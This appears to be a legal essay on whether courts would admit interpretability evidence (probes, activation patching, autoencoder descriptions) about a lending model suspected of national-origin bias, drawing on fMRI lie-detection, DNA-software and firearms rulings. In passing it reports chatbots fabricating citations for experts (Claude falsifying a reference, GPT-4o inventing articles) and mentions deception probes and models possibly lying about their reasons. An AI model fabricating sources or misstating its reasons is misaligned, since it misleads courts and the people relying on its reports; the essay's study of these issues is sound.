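Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, ran companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of billing for more expensive services than the psychiatrists had performed. The defence wanted to call Steven Laken, whose company sold lie detection by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a scan that tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Laken would have testified that Semrau was generally truthful when he denied any intent to cheat. The trial court excluded the testimony, and a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, agreed. In *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, Judge Stranch (2012) noted that no American court had previously considered whether to admit fMRI lie detection in a criminal case.

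Laken reported that studies had found accuracy rates of 86% to 97%, but conceded that one of his own, from 2009, had found only 71%. He also admitted to "a huge false positive problem": the method labelled truthful people as liars 60% to 70% of the time, and in one study it correctly identified a truthful person only 6% of the time.

Semrau passed a scan about billing codes and failed one about a separate set of charges. Laken attributed the failure to fatigue and the high false-positive rate. Two weeks later he repeated the failed scan with shorter questions, and Semrau passed. The court found this troubling because an expert could keep scanning anyone until they passed, and none of the studies appeared to have used a repeat scan this way.

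The studies also differed from Semrau's case. Their volunteers were aged 18 to 50 and had pretended to steal a ring or a watch, usually with the promise of a little extra money if the scanner didn't catch them lying. Semrau was 63, faced prison and was answering questions about events years earlier. Nobody knew the error rate for people in his situation, and the court doubted that anyone could measure it, since only Semrau knew whether he was lying.

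fMRI failed even though it did reasonably well on two of the Daubert factors, as the trial court had accepted that the technique was testable and had undergone some peer review. For-Sci-Law (2012), a blog on forensic science and law, welcomed the court's recognition that a lie detector needs two error rates, one for liars and one for truthful people. But it criticised the court for considering the realism of the studies under the factor on controlling standards. Moriarty (2026) argues more broadly that applying the Daubert factors is often not enough for brain imaging when nobody has proved that it works in real-world use. A probe could fail in the same way if its excellent published results come from texts unlike the loan application.

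The court also excluded the scans under Rule 403, which lets a judge keep out relevant evidence if the danger of confusing the issues, misleading the jury or causing unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Semrau had taken the test without telling the prosecution, so the defence could have withheld a bad result. Lie-detector evidence also intrudes on the jury's job of judging who is truthful. And although Laken could say that Semrau's answers were truthful overall, he could not say which ones were truthful or how many lies Semrau could have told and still passed.

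### DNA software

Visual comparison works well for DNA from one or two people but poorly for mixtures from more people. Probabilistic genotyping software calculates how much more likely a mixture is if a suspect contributed to it than if the suspect did not. Two appeals courts have held that this software is reliable enough for a jury to hear its results.

In *Gissantaner*, police found a pistol with three people's DNA on it in a chest that belonged to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. The smallest contributor accounted for 7% of the DNA, or eight or nine cells, and a program called STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million to 1 for that contributor being Gissantaner. The trial judge excluded the result. According to Duke Law's *Amicus Brief in Gissander* (2020), the judge's main concern was that the state police laboratory had not properly validated the software for a sample this complex.

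The Sixth Circuit reversed the ruling in *United States v. Gissantaner*. Judge Sutton (2021) relied on more than 50 peer-reviewed articles and on a study that compared mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people known not to have contributed. STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of them and falsely included about 2,700, most with low likelihood ratios, far below 49 million. The laboratory had also tested its own copy of the software on samples at least as difficult as this one. In one sample the smallest contributor supplied 4% of the DNA, and in another 26 picograms, compared with 49 picograms on the gun.

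Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, decided *Anderson* in March 2026. The case concerned TrueAllele, the program whose source code defendants have often failed to obtain. TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion that Hunter Anderson's DNA was on a gun. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Judge Bove (2026) cited 42 validation studies, eight of them peer reviewed, and a false-positive rate of 0.005% in a study of Virginia cases. Five unaffiliated programs had produced similar ratios from the same DNA profiles. The prosecution had also let the defence use a computer running TrueAllele, with about 27,000 other profiles to run through it.

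The software's developers did much of this research. The prosecution's expert in *Anderson*, who founded the company behind TrueAllele, had co-written seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies. Both courts accepted developers' research because anonymous reviewers had checked it, and the Third Circuit added that the defence could raise the expert's authorship in cross-examination. PCAST would have wanted more independence. On the courts' reasoning, a judge could not dismiss a peer-reviewed study of natural language autoencoders simply because Anthropic's researchers wrote it.

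### How far the comparisons hold

| Daubert factor | Brain scans in *Semrau* | DNA software | Patching in the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staged lies only | Mixtures from known contributors | Models with planted behaviour, and edits to the disputed application |
| Peer review | Several articles, mostly involving Laken | Over 50 articles on STRmix, eight studies of TrueAllele | Research on the method, but little on using it to prove the reason for one decision |
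| Error rate | Unknown outside the laboratory | False positives of 0.9% and 0.005% | Unknown, unless the expert measures it on copies of the model |
| Standards | None shown for real cases | Guidelines from an FBI-sponsored working group | No agreed protocol |
| General acceptance | Not shown for real cases | Over 45 US laboratories used STRmix by 2021 | Widely used in research, with disputes over what it proves |

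The lie detection test in *Semrau* closely resembles a deception probe. Researchers often train these probes on lies they instructed a model to tell, much as Laken's volunteers stole a ring on request. Nobody can independently verify whether the lender's model was lying.

The brain scan in Semrau is a poor comparison for patching. Laken could not remove one of Semrau's beliefs to see whether his answers changed, and each new scan recorded a different moment. The loan expert can copy the model, replay the same refusal as often as necessary and change one part of the computation, and the lender's expert can repeat every step. Both experts can also edit the application to test whether signs of origin affected the decision, while only Semrau could check the scan's result.

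The DNA cases are encouraging for the applicant because test models with a known answer serve the same purpose as laboratory mixtures. However, DNA follows the same biological rules in everyone, and scientists have measured how common its variants are, so tests on thousands of people provide evidence about the next suspect. Nobody has done a comparable population study of language models to find how many lending models use national origin, or how often patching gives the wrong answer about them. Models can also differ in design, size and training, so an error rate from one is weak evidence about another.

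The applicant can best answer by pointing to the laboratory's own validation in *Gissantaner*. An expert can validate a method in a similar way by planting biases in copies of the lender's model, as long as the tests are hard enough. If the smallest planted bias changed refusal rates by 20 percentage points and the alleged bias changes them by four, the expert has validated the method only on easy cases.

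### First opinion: the model represented national origin

The expert would testify that at "Decision:", the model's activations carried information that the applicant is of Filipino origin. Probing does well on condition (c), reliable methods, because logistic regression is decades old, held-out tests are standard, and the expert can report both error rates. For condition (b), sufficient data, the expert needs an accurate replay and enough applications that mention Manila but come from people who aren't Filipino. Under condition (d), the expert may give the likelihood ratio but should not testify that the model "knew" the applicant was Filipino.

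The lender's best objection is that the opinion fails condition (a) because it would not help the jury. *Daubert* calls this requirement "fit". In its example, an astronomer can help a jury decide whether a night was dark, but evidence of a full moon does not help it decide whether someone behaved irrationally, unless there are good grounds for linking the two. Similarly, a model contains a lot of information that it does not use, so detecting information with a probe does not help explain the refusal without evidence linking that information to the refusal.

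The strength of the applicant's reply depends on the defence. If the lender's lawyer tells the jury that the model could not have had information about the applicant's background, the probe result directly contradicts that claim. The applicant can also argue that the expert's opinion is one step in a longer proof. Under Rule 104(b), a judge can admit the opinion on the condition that the applicant later introduces proof that the model used that information. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has proposed rewriting Rule 104(b) because some judges misapply it, but judges would keep this power under the new version, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by the committee's chair, Judge Furman (2026).

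If the lender concedes that the model could infer origin, a judge could reasonably exclude the probe, since jurors would learn little from it and might take "represented" to mean "used". If the lender disputes that the model could infer origin, and the applicant also has evidence that the model used it, admitting the probe is the better ruling. Judges could differ on cases in between, such as when the lender neither concedes nor disputes the point.

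### Second opinion: national origin affected this refusal

The expert would testify that replacing the information associated with Filipino origin changed the model's preferred answer from refusal to approval. This testimony easily meets condition (a) because but-for causation is in dispute. The lender might object that editing the application would be enough, so the jury doesn't need to hear about activations. But the lender itself argues that the Manila sentence mattered for a lawful reason, and the patch helps test that.

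Whether condition (b) is met depends on what the lender kept. If the software deleted the model's hidden reasoning, an exact replay is impossible. A judge could then exclude the opinion for lack of an adequate basis, as in *Stephens*, the asbestos case.

Most of the argument will be about condition (c). The lender can point out that nobody knows how often patching leads a competent analyst to a false conclusion, and that Mahale found widespread disagreement between equally defensible circuit analyses. It can also cite *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), in which an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs. His experts had relied partly on studies of baby mice injected with massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of their testimony and said a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. The lender would argue that a similar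 gap exists between a drop of 2.7 in the refusal score and the conclusion that the model used national origin.

The applicant has a good reply, because the expert in *Joiner* could not observe whether the same electrician would have developed cancer without the PCBs. The loan expert can rerun the refused application on the same model without the signs of origin and compare the result with that of the patch. Using several comparison cities and random replacements helps close the gap further. The applicant can add that both DNA rulings treated testability as the main point of the testing factor, and disputes about the quality of the tests as usually a matter for the jury. The analysts in *Anderson* also made judgement calls, such as how many people had contributed to a mixture, and the court did not regard this as a serious obstacle.

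Condition (d) requires the expert's opinion to stay close to the result. If the controls support it, the expert can say that the model used information associated with Filipino origin. Saying that the model refused the loan because the applicant is Filipino would go too far, since it suggests that nothing else mattered.

Suppose the expert ran all the controls but never tested the method blind on copies with and without a planted bias. One judge could follow *Semrau* and exclude the opinion because the jury would have no error rate for the method. Another could admit the opinion, holding that the edits and controls test this particular result and that the lender can raise the missing error rate in cross-examination. Either ruling would be reasonable, and an appeals court would probably uphold it, since it reverses such decisions only for an abuse of discretion. In *Gissantaner*, the appeals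 court reversed because the trial judge had misread the factors, for instance by demanding research independent of the software's developers.

If the expert ran the blind tests and made few false accusations, excluding the opinion would be hard to justify. But a judge should exclude it if the expert tried many layers and reported only the one that worked, which would resemble Laken's extra scan.

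### Third opinion: the model has a discriminatory disposition

An expert should not use the word "discriminatory". Rule 704 allows opinions on the question the jury has to decide, but judges generally don't let experts tell the jury how the law applies. Whether a difference in treatment amounts to discrimination is partly a legal question. The expert could instead report the conditions of the test and the refusal rates, 34% for the Filipino versions of the applications and 30% for the others.

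In that form, the opinion is the easiest of the three to defend under condition (c). Civil rights groups have long sent matched pairs of testers to landlords and lenders, and the calculation is ordinary statistics. The expert doesn't need to read any activations. Under condition (b), the lender could argue that the names and cities were badly chosen or that the applications don't resemble its real ones. If the test used 2,000 of the lender's past applications and several names and cities, these objections would usually affect only the weight of the testimony. Condition (d) would prevent the expert from extending the result to other versions of the model or other instructions.

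The lender's stronger objection is that a general tendency does not explain this refusal. In the invented test of 2,000 pairs, the model refused 680 of the Filipino versions. In 130 of those cases it approved the other version. For a refused Filipino application picked at random, the chance that the signs of origin made the difference is therefore

$$\frac{130}{680}\approx 19\%$$

This is well short of "more likely than not", but the applicant does not need to prove the whole case with one witness. The result makes the patching opinion more believable and is directly relevant to a claim about how the lender treats a whole group of applicants.

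The lender could also object that this is character evidence. Rule 404 normally prevents a party from using a person's character to prove how that person behaved on a particular occasion. The rule probably doesn't apply to a model, because a model is not a person, but a judge might share the underlying concern that jurors would treat a four-point gap as proof about one applicant. A judge could reasonably exclude the disposition opinion if it is the applicant's only evidence about the model and the claim concerns this refusal alone. The opinion should be admitted if the applicant also has the patching result or if the claim is on behalf of many applicants.

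Testimony that inferred origin caused the gap would need separate support, such as the results of patching all 130 applications.

### Rule 403 and the risk of misleading a jury

All three opinions could satisfy Rule 702 and still face an objection under Rule 403. A lawyer who opposes them should raise both rules at the start. In *Semrau*, the prosecution argued Rule 403 only in a supplement about a month after its first motion, according to the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation*.

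The Rule 403 grounds in *Semrau* apply unevenly here. The applicant's expert could run private tests and withhold unfavourable results, but the lender has the model and can repeat the tests. The prosecutors could not rescan Semrau's brain as it was on the day of the original scan. The jury's role in judging honesty also matters less here, because the model is not a witness. That role matters more if the expert testifies that the model lied about its reasons and the lender relies on those stated reasons as its defence.

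Descriptions produced by a natural language autoencoder (NLA) carry the greatest risk, because jurors may mistake a phrase such as "building towards a refusal" for a confession. A judge could sensibly admit the patching result and exclude the description that led to the test.

A judge can restrict how lawyers and experts describe evidence instead of excluding it. In *Gissantaner*, Sutton suggested that a judge who fears jurors will misunderstand a likelihood ratio could require lawyers to describe it in a way that doesn't mislead. The judge in the loan case could similarly forbid words such as "thought" and "wanted", and require the expert to explain that a representation may have no effect on the decision.

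### The same opinions under *Frye*

In a *Frye* state, the disposition opinion should pass, because paired testing is familiar and widely accepted. Probing has a good chance of passing as a way to show what information activations contain. The patching opinion is the most open to challenge, because researchers accept patching as an experimental method but disagree about what its results mean. The lender could quote Google DeepMind's doubts about whether causal interventions give clean information.

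The outcome may depend on which field's acceptance counts. In *Anderson*, which applied *Daubert*, the defence argued that computer scientists and software engineers had not accepted TrueAllele. Bove answered that the relevant field was forensic DNA identification. If the relevant field for patching is interpretability research, the applicant can show that the method is widely used. If it is the forensic examination of AI models, hardly anyone works in it yet, so the applicant may have no evidence of acceptance. The lender will prefer the second definition, or a broader one that includes all of machine learning.

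State courts have used *Frye* against evidence that AI helped to create. In *Puloka*, a Washington case, the defence offered a video enhanced with AI software. In *Weber*, a New York case, an expert had checked a damages calculation with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) records that both courts found no evidence of general acceptance. An opposing party could cite these rulings against an expert who used an NLA, because an NLA is itself a pair of language models. However, the rulings don't settle whether an expert may testify about an AI model.

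*Frye* can also favour the applicant, because a judge who asks only whether a technique is generally accepted may let the jury decide whether a doubtful application of it was reliable. A federal judge must examine the application under condition (d). New technology can eventually pass the *Frye* test, as TrueAllele did in 2022 when New York's highest court found it generally accepted.

### England, Germany and France

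English courts have no single equivalent of Rule 702. In a civil case, a party needs the court's permission to use expert evidence, which must be reasonably required to resolve the dispute. *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a Scottish case in the UK Supreme Court, sets out what judges consider: whether the evidence will help, whether the witness has the necessary knowledge and is impartial, and whether a reliable body of knowledge or experience supports the opinion. The criminal courts have a more explicit reliability test, which requires a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. Under a practice direction, judges should consider factors such as the quality of the data, the margin of uncertainty and other experts' views of the method.

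The loan case would be civil, and a judge would almost certainly hear it without a jury. Exclusion would matter much less, since the judge can hear the patching opinion and explain in the judgment why it deserves little weight. The court might not permit the probe evidence if the lender admits that the model could infer origin. It could also order the two sides to share one expert, or tell their experts to meet and list their disagreements.

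English law would also make the disposition opinion more valuable. Under the Equality Act 2010, if a claimant proves facts from which a court could find discrimination without another explanation, the defendant must prove that it did not discriminate. An unexplained gap in refusal rates might shift the burden of proof, even though it would leave a 19% chance under the American calculation.

In Germany and France, the judge normally appoints the expert and sets the questions. A German court treats a report that one party commissioned as part of that party's argument, and it may need to appoint its own expert if the other side disputes the report. A French judge may consider a party's report but cannot base a decision on it alone. Neither judge has to follow the appointed expert. Because there is no jury to protect, the parties argue about the choice of expert and the wording of the questions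 rather than admissibility. An expert's report could favour one side if the question is "Did the model contain information about national origin?" and the other if it is "Would the model have approved the same application without that information?"

Finding a neutral expert could be difficult, because few people can analyse a large model and many of them work for developers. US judges can also appoint experts under Rule 706, but appointment does not guarantee neutrality. In *Gissantaner*, one of the two experts the trial judge appointed was the president of the firm that employed the defence's expert, and had already worked on the case for the defence.

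### Proposed Rule 707

Federal rulemakers have spent more than three years considering a rule for AI-generated evidence. They are concerned that a party could avoid Rule 702 by presenting a program's conclusion through someone who only ran the program. The first draft of Rule 707, which Law360 quotes, covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The evidence had to meet conditions (a) to (d) of Rule 702 if that rule would apply to the same conclusion from a human witness. The draft exempted the output of basic scientific instruments.

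The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish that draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The public comments were mixed. Many people thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and some wanted to require an expert every time. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, as LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports. The committee then prepared a new version, which Furman sets out. It would:

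- replace "machine-generated evidence" with evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence";
- keep the four conditions from Rule 702;
- ordinarily require the party to provide an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances; and
- require reasonable notice to the other side.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the new version for comment until it had consulted technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. A symposium scheduled for October was to consider whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes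 officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would probably not govern the three opinions, because a human expert would give each of them. The committee's draft note confirms that Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI. The boundary between the two rules could still cause trouble. Testimony collected by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) cites a worry that judges would have to assess a program under Rule 707 and then an expert under Rule 702.

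The rule could matter in the loan case if someone tried to do without an expert. Suppose a technician who knows nothing about NLAs prints out a description of the activations, and the applicant's lawyer offers the printout as proof of why the model refused. That looks like exactly what the committee wants to prevent. It is less clear what would happen if the lender's manager presented the model's own statement that it refused because of the employment gap. A loan officer who gave such a reason would be an ordinary witness, but an outsider who explained the model's decision would need to be an expert. (The refusal itself would raise no problem, since the applicant offers it as the event in dispute and not as a sound judgement about credit.)

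The draft note has no legal force, but a judge could already draw on it. It recommends considering whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the note says the judge should usually find that the party has not proved the method reliable, unless an expert can show that its error rate is low, for example through validation studies. An NLA's description would currently fail that test, because no one can fully explain how the two models produce it, and no one has measured how often such descriptions are wrong about decisions like this one.

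## Writing the report and answering cross-examination

If the judge admits the patching opinion, the expert's written report largely determines what the jury can hear about it. A party in a federal civil case can't use information it should have disclosed unless its failure to disclose was substantially justified or harmless. Faegre Drinker's *Failure to Fully Disclose Expert Opinions Results in Summary Judgment* (2021) describes a plaintiff who lost before trial because it hadn't fully disclosed its expert opinions.

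### What the report must contain

Rule 26(a)(2)(B), in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, lists six things that a hired expert's signed report must include. An interpretability expert should include more than the rule requires for each one.

| The rule requires | The loan expert should add |
|---|---|
| Every opinion, with its basis and reasons | The analysis plan and the tests of rival explanations |
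| The facts or data the expert considered | The model's hash, the token record, the replay check, the code and the result of every run |
| Exhibits that summarise or support the opinions | For each diagram, what the expert left out |
| Qualifications, and publications from the past ten years | The expert's own results in a blind test |
| Cases in which the expert testified in the past four years | Any ruling that excluded or limited the testimony |
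| Payment for the work | Shares, grants and free computing time from any developer |

"Considered" covers more than the data the expert relied on. If the expert saw that one patch left the refusal score unchanged and then set that result aside, the lender has a good argument that the report must include it. The rule protects drafts and most communications with the lawyer. But a log of runs is much more like notes than a draft, and Schachtman Law's *Discovery of Retained, Testifying Statistician Expert Witnesses (Part 1)* reports that courts have ordered experts to hand over their notes.

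There is a loophole, however, because a party usually can't find out what the other side's non-testifying consultant concluded. The applicant's lawyer could have a consultant try 50 analyses, then ask the testifying expert to repeat the one that helped the applicant's case. The expert could truthfully report having run only one. At the deposition, the lender's lawyer should ask who chose the method and whether the expert knows of anyone else who examined the model.

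An expert can prove that they wrote the analysis plan before the analysis without revealing it early. Before getting access to the activations, the expert sends the other side a hash of the plan, then hands over the plan with the report so that the other side can check it against the hash. The expert should specify in the plan the layers, comparison cities, replacement methods and thresholds, and what result would count against the opinion. If the expert later finds a mistake in the plan, they can depart from it but should explain why and give both sets of results.

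Unless the judge sets other dates, the report is due at least 90 days before trial, and the other side then has 30 days to rebut it. Thirty days is little time to set up a large model and repeat hundreds of analyses, so the code and settings should come with the report.

Poor records can lead a judge to exclude an opinion even if the method is sound. In *United States v. Monteiro* (2006), the judge accepted the principle behind matching cartridge cases to guns but excluded the opinion because the examiner had neither documented the match properly nor had a colleague review it. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) adds that the prosecution could offer the opinion again with proper records.

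### When AI agents run the analysis

The expert may have AI agents write and run much of the analysis. This makes it practical to test every planned combination of settings, but also easy to keep running analyses until one appears to find something. If each analysis has a 2% chance of a false alarm, 100 independent ones have about an 87% chance of producing at least one.

Judges have already dealt with experts who relied on chatbots. In *Weber*, the expert used Copilot to check his damages calculation but could not remember what he had asked it. Dyer, Karim and Park (2025) report in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* that the court tried Copilot itself and got a different value each time. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a judge excluded an expert's entire declaration because it cited two articles that GPT-4o had invented. In another case, an expert for Anthropic used Claude to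 format citations, and a judge excluded one paragraph of the expert's declaration because Claude had falsified a reference.

Dyer and colleagues advise experts to record the tools, prompts and outputs they used. With an agent, the expert should go further, because a log of several thousand steps doesn't prove that the expert understands them. The agent should produce an ordinary script that gives the same numbers without any AI, and the expert should read it and personally repeat the decisive patch. The expert must then be able to explain:

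- why the analysis used those layers and tokens;
- where the replacement activations came from;
- what each control rules out; and
- which runs the agent abandoned, and why.

The expert doesn't have to explain how the agent arrived at the analysis, since the other side can test the script without that explanation. Checking where the agent runs is necessary, though, because sending the lender's records to an outside AI service could breach the protective order.

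### Three ways to word the opinion

The applicant's lawyer might like the expert to write this:

> "The model knew she was Filipino, believed Filipinos were bad risks and wanted to keep them out. The model decided to reject her because of her origin."

If the replay, patches and controls all went well, the evidence would support a narrower opinion (with invented numbers):

> "I replayed the recorded application on the version of the model that refused it, at the lender's settings. I replaced the information associated with apparent Filipino origin and left the text unchanged. The refusal score fell from 2.0 to −0.7, which made approval the more likely answer. Changes of the same size elsewhere never moved the score by more than 0.2. Of the 240 analyses I had planned, 228 supported this conclusion. In my opinion, this information raised the probability of refusal on this application, and without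 it approval would have been more likely than refusal. The employment gap may also have made a difference. I have no opinion on how the model treats other applicants."

An expert who is afraid of cross-examination might retreat to something like this:

> "The model's internal activity was consistent with some sensitivity to demographic factors."

That is true of almost any language model, including one that never uses origin in its decisions. A finding that is equally likely whether or not the model uses origin has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a judge could exclude it under Rule 702(a) because it would not help the jury.

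The supported opinion replaces "knew" with "information associated with apparent Filipino origin". The applicant never stated her origin, so the model had only signs of it. In a lawsuit, "knew" also suggests a guilty state of mind, which must belong to the lender rather than the model.

"Believed" has no replacement, because the patches did not test whether the model has a general opinion about Filipinos. Even Anthropic had to withdraw a statement about what its own model believed. "Wanted" implies a goal that the model would pursue in other situations. One application can't establish that, and a four-point gap in refusal rates would show a tendency rather than a goal.

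The evidence supports a statement about what would have happened without the information about her origin. Unlike "because of her origin", this wording allows for the employment gap as a second cause.

An expert is safer defining "represented" once, in plain words, and using it throughout the report than writing that a model "knew" something. Researchers often use words like "knew" as shorthand, and jurors may find them easier to follow than talk of activations. But jurors will give "knew" its everyday meaning, and the expert will then have to defend that meaning under cross-examination.

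### What judges have let firearms examiners say

A judge can admit part of an expert's opinion and exclude the rest. Firearms examiners once testified that they had matched a cartridge case to one gun "to the exclusion of every other firearm in the world". *Judging Firearms Evidence* identifies 37 rulings that limited what examiners could say. The table pairs some of the permitted wordings with rough equivalents in the loan case.

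| What the judge allowed | Ruling | Equivalent for the loan expert |
|---|---|---|
| A match to a "reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" | *Monteiro* (2006) | "To a reasonable degree of scientific certainty, the model used origin" |
| A match is "more likely than not" | *Glynn* (2008) | "More likely than not, the model used origin" |
| The ammunition is "consistent with" the same gun | *Sutton* (2022) | "The results are consistent with the use of origin" |
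| The gun "cannot be excluded" | *Tibbs* (2019) | "I cannot rule out that the model used origin" |
| Only features shared by a whole type of gun | *Ross* (2020) | The measured scores, with no conclusion about use |

The first wording is the least useful because nobody has defined "a reasonable degree of certainty". The Department of Justice has told its examiners not to use such phrases unless a judge or the law requires it.

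In *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, Maryland's highest court ordered a new trial after an examiner had told the jury without qualification that bullets from a murder scene came from the defendant's revolver. Chief Justice Fader (2023) wrote that the examiner's method could show whether marks were consistent with a particular gun but could not support an unqualified match. A Maryland appeals court later approved testimony that a single unknown gun could not be excluded, according to Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner’s Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025).

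Other courts have been stricter or more lenient. In *US v. Graham* (2024), a federal judge admitted the examiner's opinion but required the Justice Department's standard wording under the amended Rule 702. Oregon's appeals court held in *State v. Adams* (Egan, 2025) that the state had not proved the examiners' method scientifically valid. A later opinion (Court of Appeals of Oregon, 2025) explains that the court was concerned that the method is subjective and that error rates differ between examiners. The state's supreme court has agreed to review *Adams*. The Superior Court of New Jersey (2025) refused to exclude a firearms expert.

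Softer wording may not change jurors' verdicts. *Judging Firearms Evidence* describes a mock-jury experiment in which only the phrase "cannot be excluded" affected the conviction rate. AFTE, the firearms examiners' professional association, objects that people interpret "consistent with" in different ways. AFTE has an interest in stronger wording, but the objection is reasonable.

The last row of the table is probably the best guide for a judge who doubts patching. The expert could report the controls and the scores before and after the patch, but not conclude that the model used origin. Jurors may draw that conclusion themselves, so the expert should also have to disclose it if nobody has measured the method's error rate. Research on fingerprint evidence suggests this disclosure could help, because even a bare admission that errors happen can affect jurors who would otherwise assume the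 expert is infallible.

### Whether pictures sway jurors

A lawyer may also want to show the jury a circuit diagram. The closest research on how this might affect jurors is about brain images. In 2008, the psychologists McCabe and Castel gave students short articles with weak reasoning, such as one that linked watching television to mathematical ability because both activate the same part of the brain. Students rated the reasoning somewhat higher when the article included a brain image than when it had a bar chart or no picture.

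In 2013, Michael and colleagues published ten attempts to replicate the finding, with nearly 2,000 participants in total, and found that the image had little or no effect. Schweitzer and colleagues had already run mock trials in which brain images had no effect beyond that of an expert's spoken evidence about a defendant's mental state.

Words may be more persuasive than pictures. Weisberg and colleagues found in 2008 that irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to non-experts. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues confirmed this in 2015 and found that brain images had no additional effect. If the same is true of AI evidence, a natural language autoencoder's description could mislead a jury more than a diagram would.

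These studies are only a partial guide to how jurors will read a circuit diagram, because a brain image shows where activity occurred, while a circuit diagram seems to show a sequence of reasons. Jurors who see arrows from "Filipino" to "risk" to "Refuse" may take them as the model's reasoning, even though the expert chose the labels. No published study appears to have tested whether jurors do this. A judge could reasonably allow only the arrows that the expert has tested by intervening in the model.

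Cross-examination can help jurors weigh technical evidence. In a 2011 experiment by McCabe, Castel and Rhodes, mock jurors convicted more often when a brain scan indicated that the defendant was lying than when a polygraph did, but the difference disappeared when cross-examination challenged the scan's validity.

### Six questions for the expert

The lender's lawyer could ask the applicant's expert these questions. The numbers in the answers are invented.

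1. "How many analyses did you run?" The expert should be able to say that there were 240 planned analyses, that 12 did not support the opinion, and that the log contains every exploratory run. A log that begins on the day of the successful run is a bad sign. Lan and colleagues include cherry-picking in their list of common pitfalls, and recommend reporting negative cases.

2. "How often does your method blame origin when origin made no difference?" A good answer is that analysts did so in 6 of 300 blind trials on models built for testing, and that the rate could be higher on the lender's model. An expert who talks about years of experience instead, or about how exactly the replay matched, probably has no error rate.

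3. "Wasn't the model just counting the cost of sending money abroad?" The expert can reply that the altered versions kept the same payment, that several went to other foreign cities, and that the model's answer still changed to approval. If the expert used only Memphis, this question may be fatal.

4. "Wouldn't the model have refused her anyway because of the employment gap?" No, because the gap was still there when the patch changed the answer to approval. The expert can readily agree that removing the gap might also have changed the answer. It is a bad sign if the expert replies by giving each cause a percentage.

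5. "How do you know you tested the same model and the same text?" The best evidence is a hash that the developer recorded at deployment, a complete token record and a successful replay of 1,000 other decisions. The work is weak if someone first computed the hash after the lawsuit began or rebuilt the prompt from memory.

6. "You altered the model, so how do you know the effect isn't your own creation?" The replacement activations came from a realistic application, random changes of the same size did almost nothing, and editing the text also produced an approval. The expert is in trouble if the effect appears only when activations go far beyond their normal range.

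### Experts with ties to developers

The lawyer will also ask who has paid the expert. Many potential experts work for developers or depend on them for access to models, and Cen and colleagues observe that independent experts are becoming scarcer. Rule 26 requires the expert to disclose payment for the case but does not expressly mention shares, research grants or free access to models. An expert should disclose these anyway, along with any agreement not to criticise a developer. Such ties matter even if only the lender is being sued, because the developer's reputation may also be at stake.

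Courts have disagreed about how much such ties matter. In *Chubbs*, the California case about the DNA software TrueAllele, the court relied largely on evidence from the program's developer, who had a financial interest in it and was testifying for the prosecution. In *Pickett*, the New Jersey court noted that the same developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies, and saw this as a reason to let the defence examine the code.

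Working for a developer can also count in an expert's favor. Fader notes that Maryland judges consider whether an opinion grew out of research the expert did independently of the lawsuit. A developer's researcher who published the method years earlier would do well on that factor, unlike an independent consultant who devised one for the case.

The most practical safeguard is for someone else to repeat the work. When prosecutors in Washington, D.C. asked independent examiners to check a laboratory's finding that one gun had been used in two killings, those examiners found that two guns had been used. The laboratory's own examiners then agreed, but after meeting their managers they reported the result as inconclusive, and the laboratory lost its accreditation.

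### Appointing a neutral expert

If a judge appoints a neutral expert under Rule 706, the parties in most civil cases pay the fee in shares the judge sets, so the lender could have to pay most of it. Both sides can still call their own experts and cross-examine the appointed one.

Judges seldom use this power, and the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, has studied why. But the rule has worked for highly technical subjects. Judge Richard Posner appointed the economist Sidak to assess patent damages, and *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (Sidak, 2013) describes the experience. Courts also used independent panels in the litigation over silicone breast implants.

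The main danger is that jurors will defer to a court-appointed expert. *§ 24.07 Court-Appointed Experts*, a textbook chapter, quotes the rule's drafters, who worried about an undeserved "aura of infallibility". The judge can reduce this danger by not telling the jury who appointed the expert.

A narrow assignment would reduce it further. In the loan case, the judge could ask the neutral expert to confirm the model's hash, check the replay and run both sides' code, without giving an opinion on why the model refused the loan. A careful engineer could do this without being a leading interpretability researcher, so the judge would have many more people to choose from.
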